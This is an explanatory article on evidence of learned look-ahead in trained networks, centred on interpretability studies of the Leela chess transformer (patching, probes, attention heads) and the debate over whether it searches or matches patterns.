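# Evidence of learned planning and look-ahead inside trained neural networks

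## What counts as planning inside a network, and how it is tested

Learned planning occurs when a trained neural network uses internal representations of future steps that nobody programmed into it. Researchers have looked for it in a network that plays chess, one that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, one that navigates mazes, and in language models, which produce text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The designers of these networks did not write a planning procedure into them, and trained them only to make good moves or good guesses at the next token.

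A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers learned during training and fixed afterwards. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which vary with the input. Most of the evidence about planning comes from reading or changing these activations.

### Optimized, or optimizing

Training optimizes a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its score on some measure. Whether the trained network itself optimizes anything when it runs is a separate, empirical question. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Their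 example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which runs no search even though someone optimized its shape to keep water in.

Whether a network plans depends on its internal procedure, and behaviour gives only indirect evidence of that procedure. Suppose we train two networks to drive a cart to the loading bay of a warehouse, always with the same floor plan. The first learns a set of reactions, such as turning left at the blue pillar and going straight on in the long aisle, and computes nothing about what happens next. The second learns a map, traces routes from the cart's position to the bay, and takes the first step of the shortest. Both reach the bay every time and score equally. If someone then stacks pallets across an aisle, the first network drives into them and the second goes round. Even that test can mislead, because a large enough set of reactions might include one for pallets.

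The essay *Selection vs Control* describes an intermediate case, in which a guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world but steers by a formula. Such a missile represents its target and computes how to reach it, but it does not search among alternatives, so it is not an optimizer under the definition above.

Why would training ever produce the route-finder? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let *P* be the optimization that training can spend, in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Let *N* be the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy, and let *f(x)* be what it costs training to build a network that does *x* bits of optimization itself whenever it runs. Training must spread what remains over all the situations, so each one receives

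(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, and training favours the *x* that makes this sum largest. An extra bit of optimization inside the network helps in every situation, while its cost gets divided by *N*. The more varied the task, the better internal search pays. Tic-tac-toe needs none, since a few rules give perfect play, whereas chess has far too many positions for tuned rules to cover easily. There is a pull the other way too: developers spend far more computation on training a network than on running it once, which favours leaving the work to training and ending up with rules. The model rests on crude assumptions, as its inventors say, and it predicts a tendency without showing that any particular network searches.

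Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches among options for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. They concede that it is hard to judge whether a given network is an optimizer without a precise general definition of the term.

A related property is retargetability, which means that someone can give a network a different goal by changing one identifiable part while the rest of the procedure still works. In the route-finding network, that part would be the stored position of the loading bay. If someone replaced it with the position of the canteen, the network would use the same map and trace routes in the same way to bring the cart to the canteen. The reacting network has no such part to replace, because the location of the bay is implicit in every left and right turn. A network that plans is not necessarily retargetable,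 though, because it might compute routes by a method that works only for loading bays.

### From heuristics to planning

"Planning" covers a range of claims, and they need different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | What the network does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Applies a learned rule from features of the present situation to an action, without considering what follows | None beyond competent behaviour; this is the default explanation |
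| Look-ahead | Uses a representation of future steps, along at least one line, to choose the present step | Activations that encode a future step, and a present choice that changes when someone alters them |
| Search | Looks ahead along several possible lines and picks among them | Representations of rival lines, and a choice that depends on comparing them |
| Planning | Forms a sequence of future actions, evaluates it by its predicted consequences, and acts on it | A readable sequence, signs that the network drops or repairs bad ones, and behaviour that follows the sequence when someone alters it |

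A strong chess move is little evidence of how a network found it. For example, a knight "fork", which attacks two pieces at once, usually wins material. A person might find a fork by working out the opponent's replies, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a network could simply learn to recognize a fork on the board and play it without working out those replies.

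The last two rows of the table do not nest perfectly, because a planner could form one sequence, detect a fault and repair it without representing two alternatives at once. Planning adds evaluation to look-ahead, which makes planning the hardest of the four claims to establish.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest definition in this literature. It says that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning (training by reward) also required an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts how the environment will respond. Those definitions would have excluded the agent studied in the paper, which is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it neither a world model nor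 a planning procedure. The newer definition requires only that the agent predict consequences somehow. This looser requirement is reasonable and stays close to usage in classical AI, where planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and in neuroscience, where it means selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. However, it makes the evidence for evaluation more important, because there is no labelled component in which researchers could observe the predictions.

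Planning is defined differently for language models, whose actions are words. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal representation of a later word that causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce a context in which it fits (backward planning). In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model that represents "accountant" early, and writes "an" instead of "a" because of it, meets both conditions. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of "Austin" may well cause the final word, but the model would write "is" anyway, so only forward planning has occurred. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that suppressing the representation of the later word change at least one of the words leading up to it.

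Both these definitions require more than predictable outputs. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its later outputs can be predicted from its present state, yet it needs no plan. But neither definition requires the model to evaluate the later word or weigh it against others. A language model that meets these definitions has shown look-ahead with a definite target, which is less than Bush and colleagues require of an agent.

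### Reading the activations

Researchers usually look for future steps in a network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, save the activations at some layer, and label each example with the fact of interest, such as the move two turns later. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the network unchanged, and test it on new examples. Most researchers prefer linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, so that the probe can do little of the computation itself.

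A powerful enough probe could find the best move in a chess position even if the network never computed it, because the move can be worked out from any activations that preserve the board. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input, and that its accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built such a control by giving each word an arbitrary label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. They then compared accuracy on these labels with accuracy on the real task. A linear probe that identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy still reached 71.2% on the arbitrary labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that linear probes tend to do better in this comparison than more complex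 ones.

Another control is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. A probe often finds something even there, because random weights scramble the input without destroying the information in it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, whose activations let a probe classify film reviews as positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. Only the probe's improvement over its accuracy on the untrained network can be attributed to training. In the chess network, the probe that Jenner and colleagues built located a future move with 92% accuracy, against 15% on an untrained copy. Bush and colleagues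 used a different baseline, a probe on the raw picture of the puzzle, to test whether the future can be predicted from the input alone.

Even with good controls, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on tasks where a given linguistic property was of no use and found that probes could still recover it. In an artificial setting, the models even encoded properties that the researchers had distributed as random noise. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found language models in which a probe could read the coming rhyme at a line break, though replacing the activations there barely affected the rhyme. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that weighted sums cannot extract.

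### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers change it and watch the output. The most precise of the common methods is activation patching, which replaces chosen activations with those from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". As *PatchLens* (2026) lays out the procedure, it takes three forward passes:

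1. Run the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt normally and note the answer, "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart from the Louvre run.

If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Repeating the third pass at every layer and position produces a map of where that information matters. The method traces only what differs between the two inputs, which is both a strength and a limitation. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a building is, so the map does not show the parts of the network that handle English or buildings.

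The direction of the swap also matters. Putting an activation from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while putting a normal activation into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, disrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Restoring just one component likewise has no effect if the behaviour needs both.

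Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution altogether, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the output gets worse, the component may have represented a future move, or it may have done something unrelated that the network also needed. Zero may also be a value that the component never takes in normal operation. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components sometimes take over its role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

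Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations, or overwrites them with it, to produce a particular new behaviour. It is a demanding test of a supposed plan because almost any large disturbance will make a network play worse, but one that makes it carry out a specific different plan is hard to explain unless the altered activations had something to do with plans. Bush and colleagues added the patterns their probes had learned for particular future moves to the agent's activations, and compared the results with those of random patterns of similar size. Even successful steering does not show how the network arrives at its plans when nobody interferes.

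All three interventions can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and they give an example from neuroscience. Silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch immediately stops its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The song stopped because the sudden silencing disturbed other circuits downstream. They recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that causal methods, as well as probes, can yield plausible explanations of random networks, and that redundancy inside a network lets incompatible explanations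 fit the same results. A single successful intervention is therefore weak evidence of search or planning. Bush and colleagues combine methods by probing for future moves, tracking how the decoded plan develops as the agent computes, and then intervening on it.

### Log odds

Studies of this kind often report the size of an effect as a change in log odds. If a network gives a move the probability *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds *L* are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)). A probability of 50% means log odds of zero.

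The unit suits the way networks compute, because their components mostly add to or subtract from the raw score, called a logit, that the network gives each option before it produces probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The same contribution can therefore look negligible in one position and decisive in another when it is measured in probabilities.

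Jenner and colleagues report log-odds reductions of 1.5 and 1.88 for the chess network. A drop of 1.5 divides the odds by about 4.5, and a drop of 1.88 divides them by about 6.6.

| Probability before | After a drop of 1.5 | After a drop of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 94% |
| 90% | 67% | 58% |
| 50% | 18% | 13% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

An average drop of 1.88 over many positions does not show how often the network would change its move, because that also depends on the move's initial probability. After a drop of that size, the network would still play a move that began at 99% but would probably switch from one that began at 50%.

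## How a chess network uses future moves to choose the present one

Chess programs usually find strong moves by search. They try a move, the opponent's replies and their own answers, then compare the resulting positions. Leela Chess Zero combines this search with a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, so it had to choose each move in one forward pass. They wanted to know whether it relies only on heuristics or also looks ahead internally.

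The network plays well even without the search. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network and no search reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that online ratings run well above those earned over the board. Jenner put the network's strength at perhaps 2400 on the official scale, the rating required of an International Master.

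### Inside the network

The network, which Jenner and colleagues call Leela, is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Leela processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes tokens of text. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each square and updates all 64 lists in every layer. The input for each square encodes the piece on it and which other squares some type of piece could reach from it in one move, so Leela does not have to learn the geometry of chess from scratch.

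Attention heads move information between squares. For every ordered pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information moves to the first square (the query) from the second (the key). Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, so Leela's 360 heads, 24 in each layer, compute about 1.5 million in a forward pass.

At the end, Leela computes a logit for every possible move, using only the final activations on the move's source square, where the piece starts, and its target square, where the piece lands. If the best move is a knight to g6, any information that favours it must therefore have reached g6 or the knight's current square by the last layer.

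Jenner and colleagues guessed that something similar holds for future moves, so that Leela represents a later rook move to h4 in the activations on h4 or on the rook's present square. They used this guess to decide which activations to examine. Later work on a newer Leela network fits the general idea. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into small interpretable features and found that the information behind a move gathers on its source and target squares over successive layers. This result covers only the move the network is about to make, so it doesn't establish where the network represents later moves.

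### Learning to imitate a search

A Leela network learns from games in which an external search chose the moves. The method comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its search, called Monte Carlo tree search, walks down a tree of possible continuations many times, starting from the current position. At each branching point it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

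*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result of the walks that have gone through the move so far, and *P*(*a*) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, *N* is the total for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. At first the search mostly tries the moves the network suggests. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and the results count for more.

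When the search stops, the share of visits that each move received becomes the network's training target. If 480 of the search's 600 walks begin with a certain knight sacrifice, training adjusts the network so that, given only the position, it assigns the sacrifice a probability of about 80%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as a cycle in which a network keeps learning to imitate a version of itself that search has made stronger. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the search results of an earlier model.

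The network received only the search's result for each first move, not the search tree or the lines examined. It could learn to match those results using heuristics, its own look-ahead, or a mixture. But because the results already reflected many steps of look-ahead, Leela is not an example of look-ahead arising in a network trained only on whether it won.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues did not expect Leela to look ahead in every position, since human players also handle many positions by judgement. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. They count each side's turn as a separate move, so the first and third moves are the player's and the second is the opponent's reply.

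Early results on tactical puzzles were noisy, probably because pattern matching solves many of them. The researchers therefore brought in a much weaker network called Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave none of the player's moves in the principal variation more than a 10% probability, so each was hard to find.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and so solved the puzzle.
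- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was obvious and there was only one third move to look for.

The second condition excludes puzzles that Leela fails. Leela may represent a wrong continuation in those puzzles, but many are possible and researchers would not know which to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

These puzzles are hard tactical positions that a weaker network, Little Demon 2, fails to solve, so the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game or how often looking ahead leads it to a wrong move. Little Demon 2's failure also does not rule out solving the puzzles with heuristics, because Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and room for many more heuristics.

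The filter could also have introduced selection bias, because Jenner and colleagues adopted it after the noisy results and found that it made the effects cleaner. However, they set the thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not tune them to the measurements. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that the filter does not test for a look-ahead mechanism, so it did not select puzzles for showing one. The filter did favour sacrifices, since the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, usually because it captures the piece just moved.

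### Changing one detail of the position

Activation patching needs a second input to take activations from. When the researchers used a random puzzle, much of the network seemed important because almost everything about the two positions differed. They needed an altered board nearly identical to the original but with a different best move.

To find one, they generated a few hundred variants of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept a variant only if it cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% while lowering the move's log odds in Little Demon 2 by no more than 0.2. They also threw out variants that clearly improved the player's position, since these often just create a better move, for example by putting the opponent's queen where the player can take it. From the remaining variants, they chose the one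 that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

The weaker network thus helps detect obvious changes. If an added pawn attacks the square where the knight would land, a crude heuristic will detect it and both networks' outputs will change. A change that affects only Leela's output must matter for a subtler reason, and patching then locates the parts of Leela that respond to it. Those parts may not be looking ahead, but they are more likely to be than parts that respond to any difference at all.

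Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game, but an altered board has no natural sequence of earlier positions. Jenner and colleagues therefore retrained the network slightly to use only the current position, and found that it played as well as before.

### Following the important square through the layers

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. This third move justifies giving up the knight on the first. The altered board differs from the original at h6, two squares up the board from h4.

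The researchers ran the network on the original position and overwrote the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They repeated this for every square and layer, and each time measured how far the log odds of the knight move fell. The square that mattered most changed as the computation went on:

| Part of the network | Most important square | Its role in the puzzle |
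|---|---|---|
| Early layers | h6 | The altered square |
| Middle layers | h4 | Where the rook will land on the third move |
| Late layers | g6 | Where the knight lands on the first move |

Two of these rows follow from how Leela works. The inputs differ only at h6, so in the early layers there is little to swap on other squares. In the late layers, g6 has to matter because the logit for the knight move depends on the activations there. But the architecture does not single out h4. The two inputs are identical on that square, so its activations can differ in the middle layers only because the network has brought in information from h6.

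The same pattern holds on average across all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered one and the two target squares. Those largest effects average only 0.55. The test is strict because it compares one square chosen in advance with whichever of the 61 others had the largest effect.

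The effect varies a good deal around the average. Erik Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering, while in others a small intervention lowers the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to about 10%. He could explain away many of the failures when he examined them by hand, but acknowledged that this might not convince others.

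The pattern does not extend to the second move, the opponent's reply, whose squares are much less important. Perhaps the reply is so obvious in these puzzles that the network barely needs to represent it, or perhaps disrupting the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. Jenner and colleagues also do not know why the information is stored mainly on target squares and hardly on source squares.

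### A head that links the third move to the first

To find what might carry information from h4 to g6, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights is the one that moves information from the third move's target square (the key) to the first move's target square (the query). In the example, these squares are h4 and g6.

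They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head's position also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square becomes more important after layer 12.

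Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. "Time" here means the order of moves in the game, since the network does this within one forward pass.

Changing this one number in 1.5 million has a striking effect, but only in a minority of puzzles. The drop was smaller than 1.5 in almost 90% of puzzles, so other routes probably carry the information as well. The finding also depends on sacrifices. In the 17% of puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, the result reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the one. L12H12 may have a different function in these puzzles. Most of the study's other effects are also weaker in them, though still in the same direction.

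### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

Looking ahead to a rook on h4 helps the network little unless it also computes what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that could help with this, which they call piece-movement heads. In some, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight could reach from it. Others follow bishop or rook moves in the same way. By inspecting attention weights, the researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers.

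To test whether these heads help compute the consequences of the third move, the researchers blocked information leaving the move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the move. In the example, no square except d4, where the rook now stands, can take in information from h4 through a rook head. They exempted d4 so that the network could still represent the move from d4 to h4 and would lose only what follows from it. They used puzzles whose principal variation runs beyond three moves, so that there were consequences left to compute.

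In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or a random square in the matching heads, had little effect. The damage therefore depends on blocking the right square in the heads for the right piece, as one would expect if Leela traces what a rook on h4 would attack.

This intervention is much broader than the one on L12H12, since it removes dozens of weights in each of more than 20 heads. These heads also process the current position, such as which pieces attack which squares, and disrupting that may cause some of the damage. The random-square control makes this less likely to explain the whole effect, but h4 is more important than a random square even without looking ahead.

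The interventions affect Leela's evaluation of the position as well as its choice of move. A second output of the network uses the same 15 layers to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Jenner and colleagues got broadly the same results when they measured the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move. Ablating L12H12 lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49. Information about the third move therefore also contributes to the evaluation.

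### Reading the third move from the activations

Patching and ablation show that the activations on h4 matter, but they do not show that those activations encode a rook move to h4. For this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, and they modelled it on L12H12. A head computes its attention weights by comparing the activations on two squares, so the probe does the same. It takes the first move's target square *t*₁, which is known from Leela's output, and gives every square *y* on the board a score for how likely it is to be the third move's target square *t*₃:

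*s*(*y*) = (*U* *h*(*y*)) · (*V* *h*(*t*₁)) + *c*

In this formula, *h*(*y*) is the list of 768 activations on square *y* after a given layer, and *h*(*t*₁) is the list on the first move's target square. The matrices *U* and *V* are the part that the probe learns. Each compresses 768 numbers into 32, and the dot multiplies the two shortened lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The score is high when the two squares match in the way that the probe has learned to look for, and *c* is a learned constant. The probe then turns the 64 scores into probabilities:

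Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = exp(*s*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*z*)), where the sum runs over all squares *z*

This kind of probe is called bilinear because its score is a weighted sum of either square's activations when the other's are held fixed. It can compute a little more on its own than a linear probe can. A second bilinear probe predicts the third move's source square from its target square.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained copy of the network. That is well above chance, since guessing among 64 squares would succeed less than 2% of the time, but it is far too low to explain the 92%.

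A probe's high accuracy does not prove that Leela uses the information the probe extracts, and Jenner told Filan that he would worry about any claim about the mechanism if he had only the probe. The interventions show clear effects, but linking those effects to future moves requires interpretation. Each kind of evidence makes up for much of the other's weakness, and both point to the same squares.

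The probe and intervention results are not directly linked, because the interventions did not act on the patterns that the probe had learned. When Jenner and colleagues did subtract those patterns from the activations, Leela often played worse, but random changes of similar size did as much harm. They also have no experiment in which adding a pattern from the probe makes Leela prepare for a different third move.

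### Limits of the study

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead along a single line of play, based on tactical positions chosen for their difficulty. They did not systematically test whether it compares several lines, which Cruz (2025) later examined in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. A reader of the Jenner paper objected that Leela might simply recognize long tactical patterns. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead happens in every position, but that heuristics often settle the move without it. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

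The largest gap is that nobody has described the algorithm. L12H12 and the piece-movement heads are at most parts of it, and other heads probably do similar work. Jenner described to Filan two procedures that would both fit the results. Leela might first represent a checkmate on h4 and then favour a move that prepares it. Or it might start from candidate first moves, such as knight to g6, and evaluate each by its best continuation.

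## Does the chess network search, or recognise long patterns?

The patching, ablation and probing results show that Leela uses information about the square where a piece will land on the third move, but not how Leela obtains that information. When Jenner and colleagues summarized their findings online, a reader replied that a network could produce all of these results by storing a great many tactical patterns that span several moves, without following any line of play.

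On the reader's account, a network first learns that the knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the enemy king stands on h8, a queen or bishop covers the escape square g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. From cases where the sacrifice fails, it then learns to avoid the move when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would have to represent whether a rook can land safely on h4, so a probe could read that information, and destroying it would make the sacrifice less likely.

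The two hypotheses predict different results on unfamiliar combinations. Suppose no position in training had a bishop blocking this particular mate. A network that searches would follow the moves as far as the rook on h4, apply what it has learned about bishops in general, and find the block. A network that relies on patterns may well compute that the bishop can reach h6, but it has never learned to connect this with the sacrifice.

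The reader turned this into a thought experiment. A network learns to output both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, but one tactical motif is removed from the checkmate examples and kept in the move examples. If the network looks ahead, it can still recognize the mate by running through the moves it already knows, whereas a network that matches patterns would miss it because it never learned that this motif leads to mate.

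Jenner doubted that there is a sharp line between searching and recognising long patterns. A rule about a rook on h4 might be broadened to cover the mirror image of the position, then every rook mate on that file, then rook mates anywhere, then mates by bishops. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle of this spectrum, and cited the attention heads that do similar work in many positions as a sign of general mechanisms. In the thought experiment, he expected the network to cope with the loss of a narrow motif but was unsure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. The reader still held that matching a pattern, however broad, differs from playing out moves, because only playing them out gives near certainty about combinations that nobody has seen before.

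Nobody has run that experiment on Leela. The closest study is *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025), which tests a different chess transformer. That network has 270 million parameters and was trained to imitate the moves of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The training data excluded every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network still solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions from beginning to end, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles, so it did not need to have seen that mix of pieces before. But the training data still included the usual tactics, and a puzzle with a third queen may depend on one of them. On much stranger boards, with up to 15 white knights, the network chose one of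 Stockfish's ten best moves only 13.8% of the time.

### A test on composed problems

The reader then tested Leela itself, using its estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. If Leela picks the first move of a mating combination because it has followed the combination to the end, it should also predict an almost certain win. If it picks the move because similar moves have tended to work in similar positions, its estimated chance of a win could be moderate or even low.

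The reader used composed problems, which are invented rather than taken from games. They look unlike the positions in Leela's training games, and their solutions are usually meant to surprise, so stored patterns should help less. The reader collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association of problem composers, removed those with nonstandard rules, and checked the rest with Stockfish, leaving 54,424. In many of these, White wins with almost any sensible move and the hard part is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was not trained to do. Only 1,895 had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were mates in fewer than ten moves.

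Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas people and search programs find longer mates harder. White was winning in every problem, but Leela's predicted winning chance was only around 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% for those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the average prediction fell to zero, even in problems that Leela solved.

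The result about depth is weak evidence, and easier to dismiss than the result about winning chances. The reader's own explanation is that the composer of a short problem has fewer moves in which to be original, so tends to put the surprise in the first one. If so, depth and strangeness vary together, and the trend may reflect composers' habits more than anything inside Leela.

Jenner answered that the problems are too hard. He thought Leela often gets the first move right by luck, because the move looks natural for reasons unrelated to why it wins, so there is no reason to expect a confident evaluation in those cases. His own puzzles exclude any where the much weaker Little Demon 2 finds the move. He predicted that on the composed problems Little Demon 2 would give the correct first move a fair probability, Leela would be less confident than on his puzzles and would often go wrong on later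 moves, and the patching effects would be smaller. The reader had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected critics to object that this selected problems that transformers are bad at.

Jenner and the reader ended up closer to agreement than they began. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The reader accepted that the results also fit a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps, but thought a substantial contribution from calculation had been ruled out. Jenner thought this conclusion was too strong to draw from one peculiar set of problems.

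They also still disagreed about what learning an algorithm would look like. The reader expected a point in training when a network learns a procedure and discards much of the stored knowledge that the procedure makes unnecessary. Small networks sometimes do this on toy tasks. Jenner agreed that Leela had probably not passed such a point, but he did not see where it would lie on his spectrum.

The reader also suggested fine-tuning Leela on help-mates, in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. The reader reasoned that a procedure for following moves would carry over to help-mates, while most knowledge of good play would be useless. Neither the reader nor Jenner ran this test. The result might not have settled much, because Jenner also expected Leela to learn help-mates faster than a new network would, but mainly by reusing something closer to pattern recognition than to search.

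### Looking further ahead

Cruz asked whether the mechanisms that handle the third move also handle later ones. A general procedure for following a sequence of moves should work in much the same way at each step, but a collection of patterns need not.

Because Leela seemed to process different kinds of puzzle differently, Cruz labelled each puzzle by the squares where successive moves land. The first square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. The player makes the odd-numbered moves.

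| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing, and the player's next move lands elsewhere |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares |
| 122 | The player's second move lands on the square of the opponent's reply |
| 11223 | The opponent replies on the player's square twice running, and the player's third move lands elsewhere |
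| 11233 | As 112, but then the opponent moves to a new square and the player follows onto it |

Patching the square of the fifth move had a strong effect in type 11223 and hardly any in type 11233. Patching the square of the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, had small effects. Probe accuracy also fell with each further move in puzzles whose later moves all land on new squares, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on an untrained network. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to reach no further than about seven moves.

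Cruz found that a future move matters most when the opponent has just replied on the player's previous square, less when the last three moves all land on different squares, and least when the player follows the opponent onto a square. This order holds for the third and fifth moves, and roughly for the seventh. The attention head L12H12, which links the third move to the first, also carries information from the fifth move to the first in some types. These results are what we would expect if Leela reuses the same machinery at several depths, and are harder to explain if it stores a separate pattern for every combination.

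Other findings look more like specialization. L12H12 matters much more in type 112 than in other three-move puzzles, and more when checkmate is near. A neighbouring head, L12H17, plays a similar role in longer puzzles and responds more strongly when there is no checkmate. In types 122 and 123 no single head has a strong effect, and a few of the longer types do not follow the general order. A uniform procedure for exploring moves would not obviously need one head for checkmates and another for everything else. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The results do support a position between the two, in which the network uses partly shared mechanisms that work only for certain families of tactics.

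Jenner and colleagues found that patching the squares of the opponent's moves had little effect. Cruz also found no significant direct effect from patching, but could identify those squares with high accuracy using probes. Leela evidently represents the opponent's replies, though nobody has shown how they influence its choice of move.

### Two lines at once

The evidence so far concerns a single line of play. As Jenner and colleagues point out, a network could follow one promising line and, if that line fails, use a rule to pick a safe move, which would be look-ahead without search.

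To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz needed positions in which it gives two lines substantial probability. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and then at least 70% to each following move in both lines. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the best line could not end in checkmate. Of roughly four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

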